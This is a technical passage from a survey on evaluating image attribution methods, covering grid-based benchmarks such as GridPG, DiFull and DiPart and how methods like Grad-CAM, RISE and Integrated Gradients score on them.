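| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

SmoothGrad scores close to chance throughout, although it had the best average rank in Nishankar and colleagues' box test. The two studies used different networks and implementations, which could explain the difference, but SmoothGrad could also be finding objects without distinguishing between classes.

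The scores also depend on the network. LRP's score rises from 0.60 to 0.92 on the same dataset when ResNet-18 replaces VGG16. There was no confidence filter, so some low scores may come from images that the network could not recognise. When Arias-Duart and colleagues replaced all of VGG16's weights with random ones, Grad-CAM's score on Dogs vs. Cats fell from 0.94 to 0.49. Randomising only the top layer reduced it to about 0.5. Grad-CAM's high scores therefore depended on what the network had learned.

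The team then used the same score to look for biases in the networks. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's map for "peacock" had a Focus score of 0.82. In another, the score was only 0.49 because part of the map lay on an iguana's head, mostly on the round plate on its cheek. The plate looks a bit like the eyespots on a peacock's feathers, and the team concluded that the network had learned to treat the round shape as evidence for "peacock".

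That is plausible. If so, the map was right and Grad-CAM did not cause the low score. The team notes that evidence in other images makes Focus underestimate a method's reliability. But one can't tell from a low score alone whether the method made a mistake or the network had a bias. One could test this by painting over the plate and checking whether the "peacock" logit falls.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the Focus score to negative attributions, which it treats as evidence for the other classes. This is debatable, because a negative attribution for the "cat" logit shows only that a pixel lowers that logit, not that it raises the "dog" logit.

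### BlockMNIST: training on the joined images

Training the network on joined images avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, created the BlockMNIST dataset for this purpose. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square pattern with diagonal lines, which is unrelated to the label.

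The trained networks were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. This supports a reference better than the class labels of a photo grid do, but it isn't conclusive, because the pattern might affect the logits without changing which one is highest.

The plain gradient nevertheless highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks. In networks trained to resist adversarial changes, it highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient in an ordinary network also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They call this feature leakage. To test it, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always in the top block. The gradient then highlighted the digit and little of the pattern, even in ordinary networks.

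They also proved a result about a simpler dataset, where each input has $d$ blocks and a signal that determines the label appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, some classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has a gradient that is the same size in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in the rest. With ten blocks, the gradient is equally large in five of them, although only one contains the signal.

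Shah and colleagues count this as a failure because the gradient doesn't single out the evidence in the given image. But the gradient is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since adding a small signal to one of the empty blocks would change the output. In the noise-free version of the dataset, those blocks are all zeros, so Input×Gradient would score them zero and mark only the block with the signal. The reference is therefore fair for methods meant to measure what each pixel contributed, but less so for methods that measure the effect of changing a pixel.

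### Hybrid documents

The same idea works for text, where it was used before GridPG. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used Yelp reviews labelled as positive or negative and posts from 20 internet newsgroups labelled by topic. They split the test documents into sentences, shuffled them and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. A network classified each hybrid document, and an attribution method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest for the predicted class came from an original document with that label. Only the top word counted, as in the original Pointing Game.

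The team discarded a hybrid if none of its ten sentences came from a document with the predicted label, because no word in it could count as a hit. This removed less than 0.1% of the Yelp hybrids but 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids.

A human annotator would be a worse source for this reference. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network will probably learn to associate it with that topic. One attribution method marked the name as relevant, but the post's human annotator did not. In a hybrid document, the name would count as valid evidence for "electronics", just as the pasture counts in the sheep's cell.

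The table shows the results of two methods for a GRU, a network that reads text word by word. LIMSSE, which the team proposed, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for short snippets of the text.

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 69% | 20% |
| Size of the gradient | 61% | 45% |
| LIMSSE | 94% | 85% |

Chance is so high on Yelp presumably because the network usually predicts the label that most sentences have. The size of the gradient does worse than chance there. Poerner and colleagues suspect this is because it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

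They acknowledge that a positive review may contain negative passages and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. They think this makes the absolute scores unreliable but leaves the comparisons between methods valid. As with the Pointing Game, whether the comparisons are valid depends on how the methods fail. If a positive review includes the sentence "the soup was awful" and the network responds to it as negative, an accurate method for explaining the "negative" output will point to that sentence, and the test will count this as a miss.

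### Certified GridPG

Changes to a photograph that are too small to see can alter a saliency map without affecting the prediction. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, combine the grid test with a guarantee against such changes. They mark the top $K$ percent of pixels in each map as important and the rest as unimportant. They repeat this for 100 copies of the grid with random noise added. They certify a pixel as important if they are statistically confident that it would be in the top $K$ percent for more than 75% of noisy copies.

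A mathematical theorem then guarantees that the pixel keeps this status under any change to the input smaller than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the 75% threshold, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so 0.10 is small. Changing a single colour value by 0.10 would use up the whole allowance.

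Certified GridPG is the share of pixels certified as important that lie in the correct cell. The team calculated it for 12 attribution methods on five networks, using 100 grids per method. At $K = 10$, LRP, RISE and Occlusion had nearly perfect scores on ResNet-18. The team suggests that certifying fewer pixels improves a method's focus.

However, some of the improvement comes from the size of the correct cell, which covers 25% of a 2×2 grid. If $K$ is 50 and all the important pixels are certified, at least half of them must lie outside the cell, so the score cannot exceed 0.5. At $K = 10$, they can all fit inside.

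A method can exceed that ceiling if many of its pixels outside the cell fail certification. The plain gradient had the highest certified score of the backpropagation methods on ResNet-18's input at $R = 0.10$, although almost none of its pixels could be certified either way. Readers therefore need to consider the score together with the share of certified pixels, which Anani and colleagues also report. LRP and RISE did well on both measures. Certification guarantees only stability, so a map that highlights the wrong cell every time can be fully certified.

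### Vision transformers and the two meanings of GridPG

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, applied GridPG to vision transformers. Their method, DAVE, starts from the gradient but leaves out the part that comes from changes in the network's internal weightings, such as its attention. It averages the result over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, then multiplies it by the input. The team used 500 2×2 grids and also calculated the energy score with boxes on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of the results, in percent, were:

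| Method | GridPG, ViT-B | GridPG, DINO | Box energy, ViT-B | Box energy, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 32.7 | 33.3 | 55.3 | 70.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 37.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 29.0 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 76.0 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 50.0 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 51.3 | 78.6 | 83.4 |

LeGrad, AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP are methods designed for transformers. DINO is a transformer trained on unlabeled images, and the team added a classification layer to it.

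On DINO, LeGrad places more than 82% of its attribution inside the boxes, the second-highest share in that column, but its GridPG score is only 4 points above chance. This is most likely because its maps highlight objects regardless of the class in question, a problem that shows up in a grid but not in a photograph with one main object.

The score depends on the network as well as the method. On a B-cos transformer, which is designed to be easier to explain, Input×Gradient scored 55.7% and DAVE scored 84.0%. The transformer's built-in explanation scored 79.7%.

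Low scores on ordinary transformers may be caused by the grid test rather than the methods. Attention lets every patch influence every other patch from the first layer, so the logit for a grid may be far from the average of the logits for its four images. The networks also take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. If the team shrank the grids to fit, each photograph was only 112 pixels wide, and the network may no longer have recognised it as confidently as the filter required.

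*DAVE* also gives two definitions of GridPG. The main text describes it as a test of whether the highest point of the map lies in the correct region, while the appendix gives the usual formula for the share of positive attribution. The reported numbers fit the appendix. A hit rate over 500 grids would be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points with one map per grid, or of 0.05 points with four. Input×Gradient's score on ViT-B is 32.67%, which is neither. (The team dropped grids without any positive attribution, but that should hardly ever happen with Input×Gradient.)

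The difference matters when comparing scores between papers. With cell sums of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the usual formula gives 0.6, but a peak test would give 1 or 0, depending on where the highest pixel is. Certified GridPG would give a third result, because it counts pixels regardless of how much attribution each has.

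## DiFull and DiPart: cutting the connections between image regions and outputs

In GridPG, a faithful map can lose points for highlighting a foxhound that raised the "beagle" logit. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) solves this problem by changing the network. In its DiFull test, pixels outside a cell cannot affect that cell's logits, so any attribution to them is a mistake. Its DiPart test cuts fewer connections, so it does not guarantee that outside pixels have no effect.

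### Giving each cell its own head

GridPG gives the network the whole grid at once and reads a single logit for each class. DiFull changes this in four steps:

1. Remove the global pooling, which mixes the scores of the four cells.
2. Give each cell its own copy of the classification head, with the original weights.
3. Pass each of the four images through the backbone separately, so that no feature map combines pixels from two cells.
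4. Apply each head only to the feature maps of its own cell, and read the logit for that cell's class from that head.

The network needs no further training. It now has four "sheep" logits, one for each cell, and the attribution method has to explain a particular one of them. If $B$ is the backbone and $h^c$ is the head's score for class $c$, the logit of class $c$ for cell $k$ is

$$S_k^c(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = h^c(B(x_k))$$

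The other three images do not appear on the right-hand side, so

$$\frac{\partial S_k^c}{\partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \ne k$$

The derivative is zero for every possible input, so replacing the piano in the next cell with a bus or random noise would not change the sheep's logit. A zero derivative at only one input would be weak evidence of independence, because a function can be flat at one point and still depend on its input elsewhere.

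Rao and colleagues note that separate passes are equivalent to setting a filter's weights to zero wherever they overlap another cell. For example, suppose a filter with weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ is centred on $x_4$, the last pixel of the left-hand image. In a joined grid, its output is $w_1 x_3 + w_2 x_4 + w_3 x_5$, where $x_5$ belongs to the image on the right. Setting $w_3$ to zero at this position leaves $w_1 x_3 + w_2 x_4$. Processing the left-hand image alone gives the same result, because the network pads the image's edge with zeros and multiplies $w_3$ by one of them. The same holds in every convolutional layer. Each head also has zero weights on the feature maps of the other three cells.

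With separate passes, the network also never has to process an unfamiliar collage. Each head produces the same logits that the original network would give for that photograph alone, so if the network classified the photograph with 99% confidence before, it still does.

DiFull needs no more computing power than GridPG, since four images of 224 by 224 pixels have as many pixels in total as one grid of 448 by 448. VGG's classifier takes a 7 by 7 block of features, so GridPG applies it at 64 positions in a 2×2 grid, while DiFull applies it four times.

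Processing the four images together as a batch is convenient, but it could break the guarantee in networks with batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale features using an average and a variance, which are normally fixed numbers stored during training. If someone leaves the network in training mode, the layers calculate them from the current batch instead, and the piano can affect the sheep's logit again.

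### Why not paint the other cells black?

A network still receives a blacked-out patch as input, and Rao and colleagues point out that the patch's shape and position can influence the network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues found a strong effect when they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in a photograph of a flatworm. Depending on which patches they chose, a ResNet-50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Across many ImageNet photographs with half the patches missing, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

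If the black squares caused the "crossword puzzle" prediction, a faithful map should highlight them, but a benchmark designed on the assumption that they cannot affect the output would count that map as wrong. Jain and colleagues found that training a ResNet on images with missing patches reduced the problem, but the saliency maps would then explain a different network. DiFull keeps the original weights and cuts only the connections between cells.

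### Repeating a class

In GridPG, a program can still get a perfect score by finding the named object without using the model. To prevent this in DiFull and DiPart, Rao and colleagues put two different photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, and images of other classes in the other two cells.

Suppose both corners show sheep, and a saliency method has to explain the "sheep" logit from the top left head. Only the top left photograph can influence that logit. A method that marks anything sheep-like will probably mark both animals, and if it gives them equal credit, it scores 0.5. This arrangement would be unfair in GridPG, because both sheep would contribute to the single "sheep" logit.

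The method also has to explain the "sheep" logit from the bottom right head. If it returns the same map both times, its two scores are shares of the same total, so

$$L_{\text{top left}} + L_{\text{bottom right}} \le 1$$

and their average cannot exceed 0.5, however the map divides its attribution. This limit applies to any program that recognises objects but ignores the network's connections.

The team scored only the two corners with the repeated class, because in the other cells a program that simply finds the named object could still get a perfect score. With two scored cells per grid, they needed 1,000 grids to get 2,000 maps per method. GridPG, which scores all four cells, needed 500.

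Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, used a similar design without a grid. They trained a version of VGG16 in which the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. For one set of test images, they joined the upper part of one animal photograph to a strip from another photograph of the same species. For a second set, they used an image generator to create pictures of two stacked animals, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the bottom 54 rows. These pictures have no visible seam, so they look more natural than a grid.

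Their network had to be trained with the connections already cut, and it classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut. DiFull avoids this drop in accuracy by using an existing network, but it can only disconnect whole images from each other.

### DiPart and leakage across the border

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull might seem artificial, since typical networks do not process parts of their input in isolation. They offer DiPart as a more natural alternative. It keeps the separate heads, but the backbone processes the whole grid in one pass, with all its weights intact. Each head pools the positions whose receptive fields are centred within its own cell. Some of these receptive fields extend across the border, so pixels in neighbouring cells can still affect that head's logit.

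A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let a row of eight pixels contain two images, the first in pixels 1 to 4 and the second in pixels 5 to 8. The backbone has two layers. Each layer replaces every value with the sum of that value and its two neighbours, and counts anything beyond the ends of the row as zero. After two layers, positions 3 and 4 contain

$$x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4 + x_5 \quad \text{and} \quad x_2 + 2x_3 + 3x_4 + 2x_5 + x_6$$

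Both positions belong to the first image, but they now depend on pixels 5 and 6 of the second image. If the head for the first image adds up positions 1 to 4, each pixel has the following weight in that head's logit. The GridPG row gives the weights when the head adds up all eight positions.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridPG | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
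| DiPart, first image | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DiFull, first image | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 4 has a weight of 6 in DiPart but 5 in DiFull, because DiFull also cuts one of the pixel's routes to the head, which crosses the border in the first layer and comes back in the second.

If every pixel has the value 1, the DiPart logit is 31, and the second image contributes 4 of those units. A map that divided the logit exactly would score 27/31, or 0.87, so a DiPart score below 1 does not prove that a map is wrong. If the images were 100 pixels wide, the second image would still contribute 4 units, but the logit would be 895 and an exact map would score 0.996.

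The amount of leakage therefore depends on how large the receptive fields are compared with the cells. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of a receptive field as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the distance a filter moves between neighbouring positions. In the example above, $r = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5$, which matches the five pixels that affect position 4.

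Araujo and colleagues report a receptive field of 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. The formula gives 268 for VGG19, which Rao and colleagues used along with ResNet-152. Their grid cells were 224 pixels wide, so a VGG19 head can reach almost 120 pixels into the next cell. A ResNet-152 head can reach every pixel in the grid, so strictly speaking, DiPart disconnects nothing in that network.

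The leak is much smaller in practice than these numbers suggest, because pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence. A central pixel can reach the output by many routes and a pixel at the edge by only a few, which is why the weights in the example fall from 3 to 1. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in simple networks the influence approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers of equally weighted filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

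$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

With 20 layers and filters of width 3, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence is only 3.7 pixels. About 95% of the influence therefore comes from the middle 15 pixels. Trained networks are more complicated, and Luo and colleagues found that the influential area grows during training. Still, DiPart maps from VGG19 are broadly consistent with influence being concentrated near the middle. Rao and colleagues report that gradient-based methods marked only a thin strip outside the correct cell, and that the difference from DiFull was hard to see.

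Taimeskhanov and colleagues faced the same kind of leakage. They cut the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows (64%) of the last feature maps, but this disconnected only the bottom 24% of the image, because the receptive fields of the remaining five rows extended far down the photograph. They counted attribution as an error only in that 24%, where the pixels were guaranteed not to affect the output. The same approach would work for DiPart with VGG19 if the scoring ignored the part of the neighbouring cells that a head can reach, but with ResNet-152 it would leave no pixels to score.

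### What a perfect score leaves open

Rao and colleagues label the regions of a DiFull grid "possible" and "impossible" on a poster about the two tests. An "impossible" region certainly had no influence on the output being explained, but a "possible" region is only one that could have had some. If the "possible" cell shows a sheep in front of a fence, the network may have responded to the sheep's face, its wool or the fence, and DiFull does not distinguish between them. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over that cell scores 1, and so does random noise confined to it.

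It would be easy to write a useless method that always passes. It could calculate the gradient, find the cell where the gradient is not zero, and fill that cell with random numbers, using the network only to identify the connected cell.

Rao and colleagues therefore call good localization on DiFull necessary but not sufficient for a good attribution method. A method is unfaithful if it gives substantial credit to pixels that cannot affect the output, but one that avoids this may still be wrong about everything inside the cell.

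HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies each value in the feature maps by its own gradient, whereas Grad-CAM uses one average gradient for each map. In the experiment with stacked animals, HiResCAM put nothing in the disconnected 24% of the image, which is a perfect result. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61%, because the gradient was zero in all nine disconnected rows of the feature maps. More than a third of the image could therefore influence the network without ever receiving credit.

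The DiFull score also misses some errors that the construction could reveal, because it uses the GridPG formula, which counts only positive attribution. If a map gives +5 to the sheep's cell and −5 to the piano's, it scores 1, although the piano could not have lowered the logit either. This problem does not arise for the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, because the team took absolute values first. A map with no positive values scores 0 by convention, even if it is blank in every disconnected cell.

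Enlarging a coarse map also smears some attribution across the border, so a score slightly below 1 can have a harmless cause.

How much failing DiFull matters for ordinary photographs is debatable, since few of their pixels are completely disconnected from the output. Rao and colleagues suggest it could matter when a model has learned to rely on a fixed part of the image. In an invented example, a network classifies pictures from a security camera using only the time printed in the corner. An engineer would need a map that left the rest of the picture blank, but a method that fails DiFull might highlight a person who had no effect on the output.

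### Vision transformers

Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work. DiFull should work on a transformer with almost no changes, but DiPart loses most of its purpose.

A transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, describe attention as a weighted sum over all the tokens, with weights that come from a softmax. The weight of token $j$ in the new value of token $i$ is

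$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a score that the layer calculates from the two tokens. Exponentials are always positive, so every token gets some weight. After one attention layer, the tokens for the sheep's cell can already depend on every pixel of the piano and the bus. Giving the sheep's cell its own head at the end of the network would not undo this.

The amount of mixing varies. An attention layer contains several units, called attention heads, that each calculate their own weights. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that some heads draw on much of the image even in the lowest layers. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found that all heads do so in the highest layers. They also found that tokens still depended strongly on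 their own patch, because connections that skip the attention layers carry each token's earlier value forward.

In a convolutional network, the other cells influence a cell's output mostly through a strip along the border, but in a transformer that influence could come from anywhere in the grid, so DiPart would reduce it by an unknown amount. Many transformers also predict the class from a single extra token instead of pooling the patches, so an experimenter would have to change the model to give each cell its own classification head.

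DiFull avoids these difficulties by using separate passes. The equation $S_k^c = h^c(B(x_k))$ holds for any backbone, so the derivative with respect to the other cells is still exactly zero. Each photograph is also the size the transformer normally receives, and each pass has its own extra token.

To cut the connections within a single pass, the experimenter would have to remove the scores between tokens in different cells before calculating the softmax, for example by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity. If the experimenter only set $a_{ij}$ to zero afterwards, those scores would remain in the softmax's denominator, and a change to the piano could still shrink all the weights within the sheep's cell.

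A transformer might allow a version of DiFull on ordinary photographs. Jain and colleagues removed parts of an image by deleting their tokens before the transformer processed them. When parts of a flatworm were removed, the transformer still predicted "flatworm" or a reasonable alternative such as "sea slug". In a photograph of two sheep, an experimenter could delete the tokens for one sheep and check whether an attribution method still marked it. The deleted pixels could not affect the output as long as each token came only from its own patch. Some transformers begin with several convolutional layers, which would let the deleted pixels affect neighbouring tokens.

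But passing DiFull would be weak evidence for some transformer methods. Attention rollout averages the attention weights in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices. If no attention crosses between cells, the product's entries linking different cells are all zero, so rollout would automatically score 1. But rollout ignores the class, so its maps for "sheep" and "tractor" would be identical. Repeating a class would not reveal this, because the two heads are in different cells and rollout would mark the correct cell for each. Nishankar and colleagues found that rollout localized poorly on ordinary photographs.

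Later studies of transformers, including work by Wróbel and colleagues and *How to Probe* (2025), have tended to use GridPG. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) comes closest to DiFull. It applies the transformer to each 2×2 grid in windows of 224 by 224 pixels, moving 112 pixels at a time, to avoid giving the model a whole unfamiliar grid. Of the nine resulting windows, four each cover exactly one photograph and the other five straddle two or four. The procedure would become DiFull if each class were read only from the window that covers its own photograph.

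## What attribution methods score on DiFull and DiPart

Rao and colleagues first ran GridPG, DiFull and DiPart in 2022 on two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. In the longer version of the study, they added VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, and tested LRP. They applied every method at the input image, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

Most of the scores are published as box plots, so the table describes the main pattern in words. Chance level is 0.25 in all three tests.

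| Method | GridPG, input | GridPG, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | near chance | high | near perfect at every layer |
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation | near chance | at or near chance | near perfect at every layer |
| LRP, positive contributions only | high | high | near perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | at or below chance | high | poor at the input, below its GridPG score at the last layer |
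| Layer-CAM | noisy | uneven | near perfect at every layer |
| Occlusion | uneven | high | near perfect at the input, slightly lower at later layers |
| RISE | uneven | uneven | poor |

The pattern was similar on all seven networks, and on a version of VGG11 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10.

### Gradient methods: perfect on one test, near chance on another

In DiFull, the derivative of the sheep's logit with respect to any pixel of the piano is zero, so every method that multiplies or averages such derivatives assigns the piano zero attribution. The small drops in score at later layers come from enlarging the coarse maps.

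GridPG leaves all the cells connected, so the gradient can be non-zero everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient tends to change sign erratically from one pixel to the next. GridPG discards the negative values, and the remaining positive ones are almost as common in the other cells as in the correct one. The two results are consistent because DiFull confines the noise in these maps to one cell without removing it.

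The plain gradient at the last layer shows even more clearly that a method can pass DiFull without using the photograph. In five of the seven networks, this layer feeds straight into global average pooling, so the derivative of the logit with respect to feature map $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position. As Rao and colleagues point out, all the activations get an equal share. The resulting map is flat and would be the same for any photograph. It scores 0.25 on GridPG, but in DiFull it fills the connected cell evenly, leaves the others blank and gets a nearly perfect score.

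Most methods score similarly on DiPart and DiFull. The main difference is that on DiPart, the gradient methods and Layer-CAM score somewhat lower at layers closer to the input. Nothing leaks in from neighbouring cells at the last layer, but leakage grows with the receptive fields towards the input, and an accurate map would show it.

### Why Grad-CAM marks both sheep

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradient over all positions. Suppose one feature map is 4 in the top left and bottom right cells, which both show sheep, and 0 in the other two. The head for the top left cell has a gradient of 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

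| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Input×Gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average gradient is 1/4, so Grad-CAM gives both sheep 4 × 1/4 = 1. Input×Gradient multiplies each activation by its own gradient and assigns nothing to the second sheep. Layer-CAM also weights each position separately, so it passes DiFull, while Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM fail.

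In the networks that end in global average pooling, both "sheep" heads have the same weights, so Grad-CAM computes the same averages, and therefore the same maps, for both. Its mean score cannot exceed 0.5.

However, this failure does not occur when people use Grad-CAM in the normal way, at the last layer of a ResNet. Draelos and Carin (2020) proved in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM at the last layer agrees with HiResCAM if the network ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. In such a network, the gradient of each feature map is the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. DiFull makes the gradient uneven by giving each cell its own head. For an unmodified ResNet, the low DiFull score is a warning about using Grad-CAM at an earlier layer or in a different network.

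Grad-CAM also fails on networks that give different positions different weights, such as the one Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained to ignore the bottom of the image. They divided the size of each map in the disconnected strip by its size over the whole image, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared values. On the joined animal photographs, the average was 20% for Score-CAM, 23% for Grad-CAM and 29% for Grad-CAM++. The strip covers 24% of the image, but a uniform map would score $\sqrt{0.24}$, or 49%, because the score is a ratio of sizes and not a share of attribution. Grad-CAM scored well below that, but the correct score is zero. Eigen-CAM, which uses the main pattern in the feature maps and no gradients, scored 52%, about the same as a uniform map.

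They also proved that Grad-CAM's expected score is positive in disconnected areas of a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, as long as the image is not blank there. This proof is weaker evidence than the experiment on the trained network, because with random weights the sum that Grad-CAM computes is as likely to be negative as positive, and setting the negative values to zero makes the average positive.

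In their own experiments, Draelos and Carin used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step. They report that HiResCAM's maps had a distance of zero from the locations the model used, while Grad-CAM's maps always differed from those locations. HiResCAM's zero distance is guaranteed, because in these networks its formula is the same as Draelos and Carin's definition of the locations used.

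Their comparison with annotated objects is more informative. They chose the best threshold for each method and class, then measured how well the maps on the ResNet variant overlapped with the masks in PASCAL VOC 2012. The average overlap (IoU) was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who for most classes judged Grad-CAM's to be bigger and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM averages the gradient, which can spread its map over parts of an object that contain the right features but contribute little to the model's output for the class. This averaging makes Grad-CAM fail DiFull, but it can improve the method's results in a test based on masks.

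### Occlusion and RISE

Covering part of a disconnected photograph cannot change the output, so Occlusion should give it no credit except near the border with the connected cell, where one patch can cover pixels from both cells and spread the credit over all of them. At the input, Rao and colleagues used patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which can extend at most 15 pixels into a neighbouring cell 224 pixels wide. At the last layer, they used patches of 5 by 5 positions. Each cell of ResNet152's last feature maps is only 7 positions wide, so a patch that covers one column of the connected cell can also cover four columns of its neighbour. Smaller patches would reduce the error but require more runs of the network.

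RISE did poorly in all three tests. Rao and colleagues explain that a pixel in another cell gets credit whenever it is visible in the same random mask as the pixels that matter. The formula that Petsiuk and colleagues published shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each mask shows or hides whole cells, each with a probability of one half, and the "sheep" score is 0.9 when the sheep's cell is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden. RISE gives each cell the average score over the masks in which it is visible. That is 0.9 for the sheep's cell and 0.5 for each of the others, although they have no influence. The DiFull score is then

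$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 3 \times 0.5} = 0.375$$

Adding more masks would make these averages more precise, but it would not reduce the 0.5 to zero. This may be why Rao and colleagues got similar results when they used 6,000 masks instead of 1,000 in some experiments.

The map in this example still ranks the right cell first. That could explain why RISE was among the best methods in Certified GridPG, which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels. Anani and colleagues, whose team includes one of DiFull's designers, found that RISE also offered the best balance of stability and localization on the transformer they tested. RISE's low DiFull score therefore matters little to someone who only wants to find the most important region, but it matters more to someone who reads every coloured pixel as evidence.

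### Comparing methods at the same depth

To compare Grad-CAM and the gradient methods at equal depth, Rao and colleagues split each network into two functions,

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}(f_{\text{pre}}(x))$$

and treat the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as if it were the input. Every method then has to explain the same part of the network, $f_{\text{explain}}$. They call this scheme ML-Att, for multi-layer attribution.

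At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient localize about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG. At the input, Grad-CAM highlights edges in all four cells, whatever the class. In repeat tests across the full depth of all seven networks, the two gradient methods improved steadily towards the last layer. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM scored poorly until near the end, and LRP scored highly throughout.

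Rao and colleagues conclude that the methods may have similar explanatory power when the comparison is fair. For the five networks with global average pooling, part of this agreement is a mathematical identity. The logit is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, so Input×Gradient gives position $(i,j)$ a score of

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM gives the same result, except that it removes negative values, which GridPG ignores. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also reduces to this expression. The VGG networks have classification heads with several layers, and the methods do not reduce to the same expression there. Still, on VGG19, all the methods showed moderate to strong rank correlations with each other at the last layer, so they tended to do well on the same grids.

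Computing attributions at the last layer raises the GridPG score of the gradient methods, but the map then explains only the last step of the network's calculation. Explaining the whole network gives finer maps that often localize poorly. Neither choice suits every purpose, but if a comparison uses the last layer for some methods and the whole network for others, readers can easily mistake the effect of depth for a difference between methods.

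### Smoothing and batch normalization

Rao and colleagues also found that blurring improves some of the noisy maps at the input. They blur each map, including its negative values, with a Gaussian filter $K$ pixels wide and with standard deviation $K/4$.

Averaging attributions over neighbouring pixels can help, as an invented example shows. Suppose Input×Gradient gives four neighbouring pixels of a sheep the values +5, −4, +5 and −4, and four pixels of a piano +4, −5, +4 and −5. The positive values add up to 10 on the sheep and 8 on the piano, so the sheep gets only 56% of the positive attribution. If we average each group first, the sheep gets +0.5 and the piano −0.5, so all the positive attribution is on the sheep.

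The averages are meaningful because the tested networks are piecewise linear. In such a network, the Input×Gradient values of all pixels add up to the logit, apart from the biases' contribution. If each output position depends mostly on a small area, the sum over that area is roughly the local contribution to the logit.

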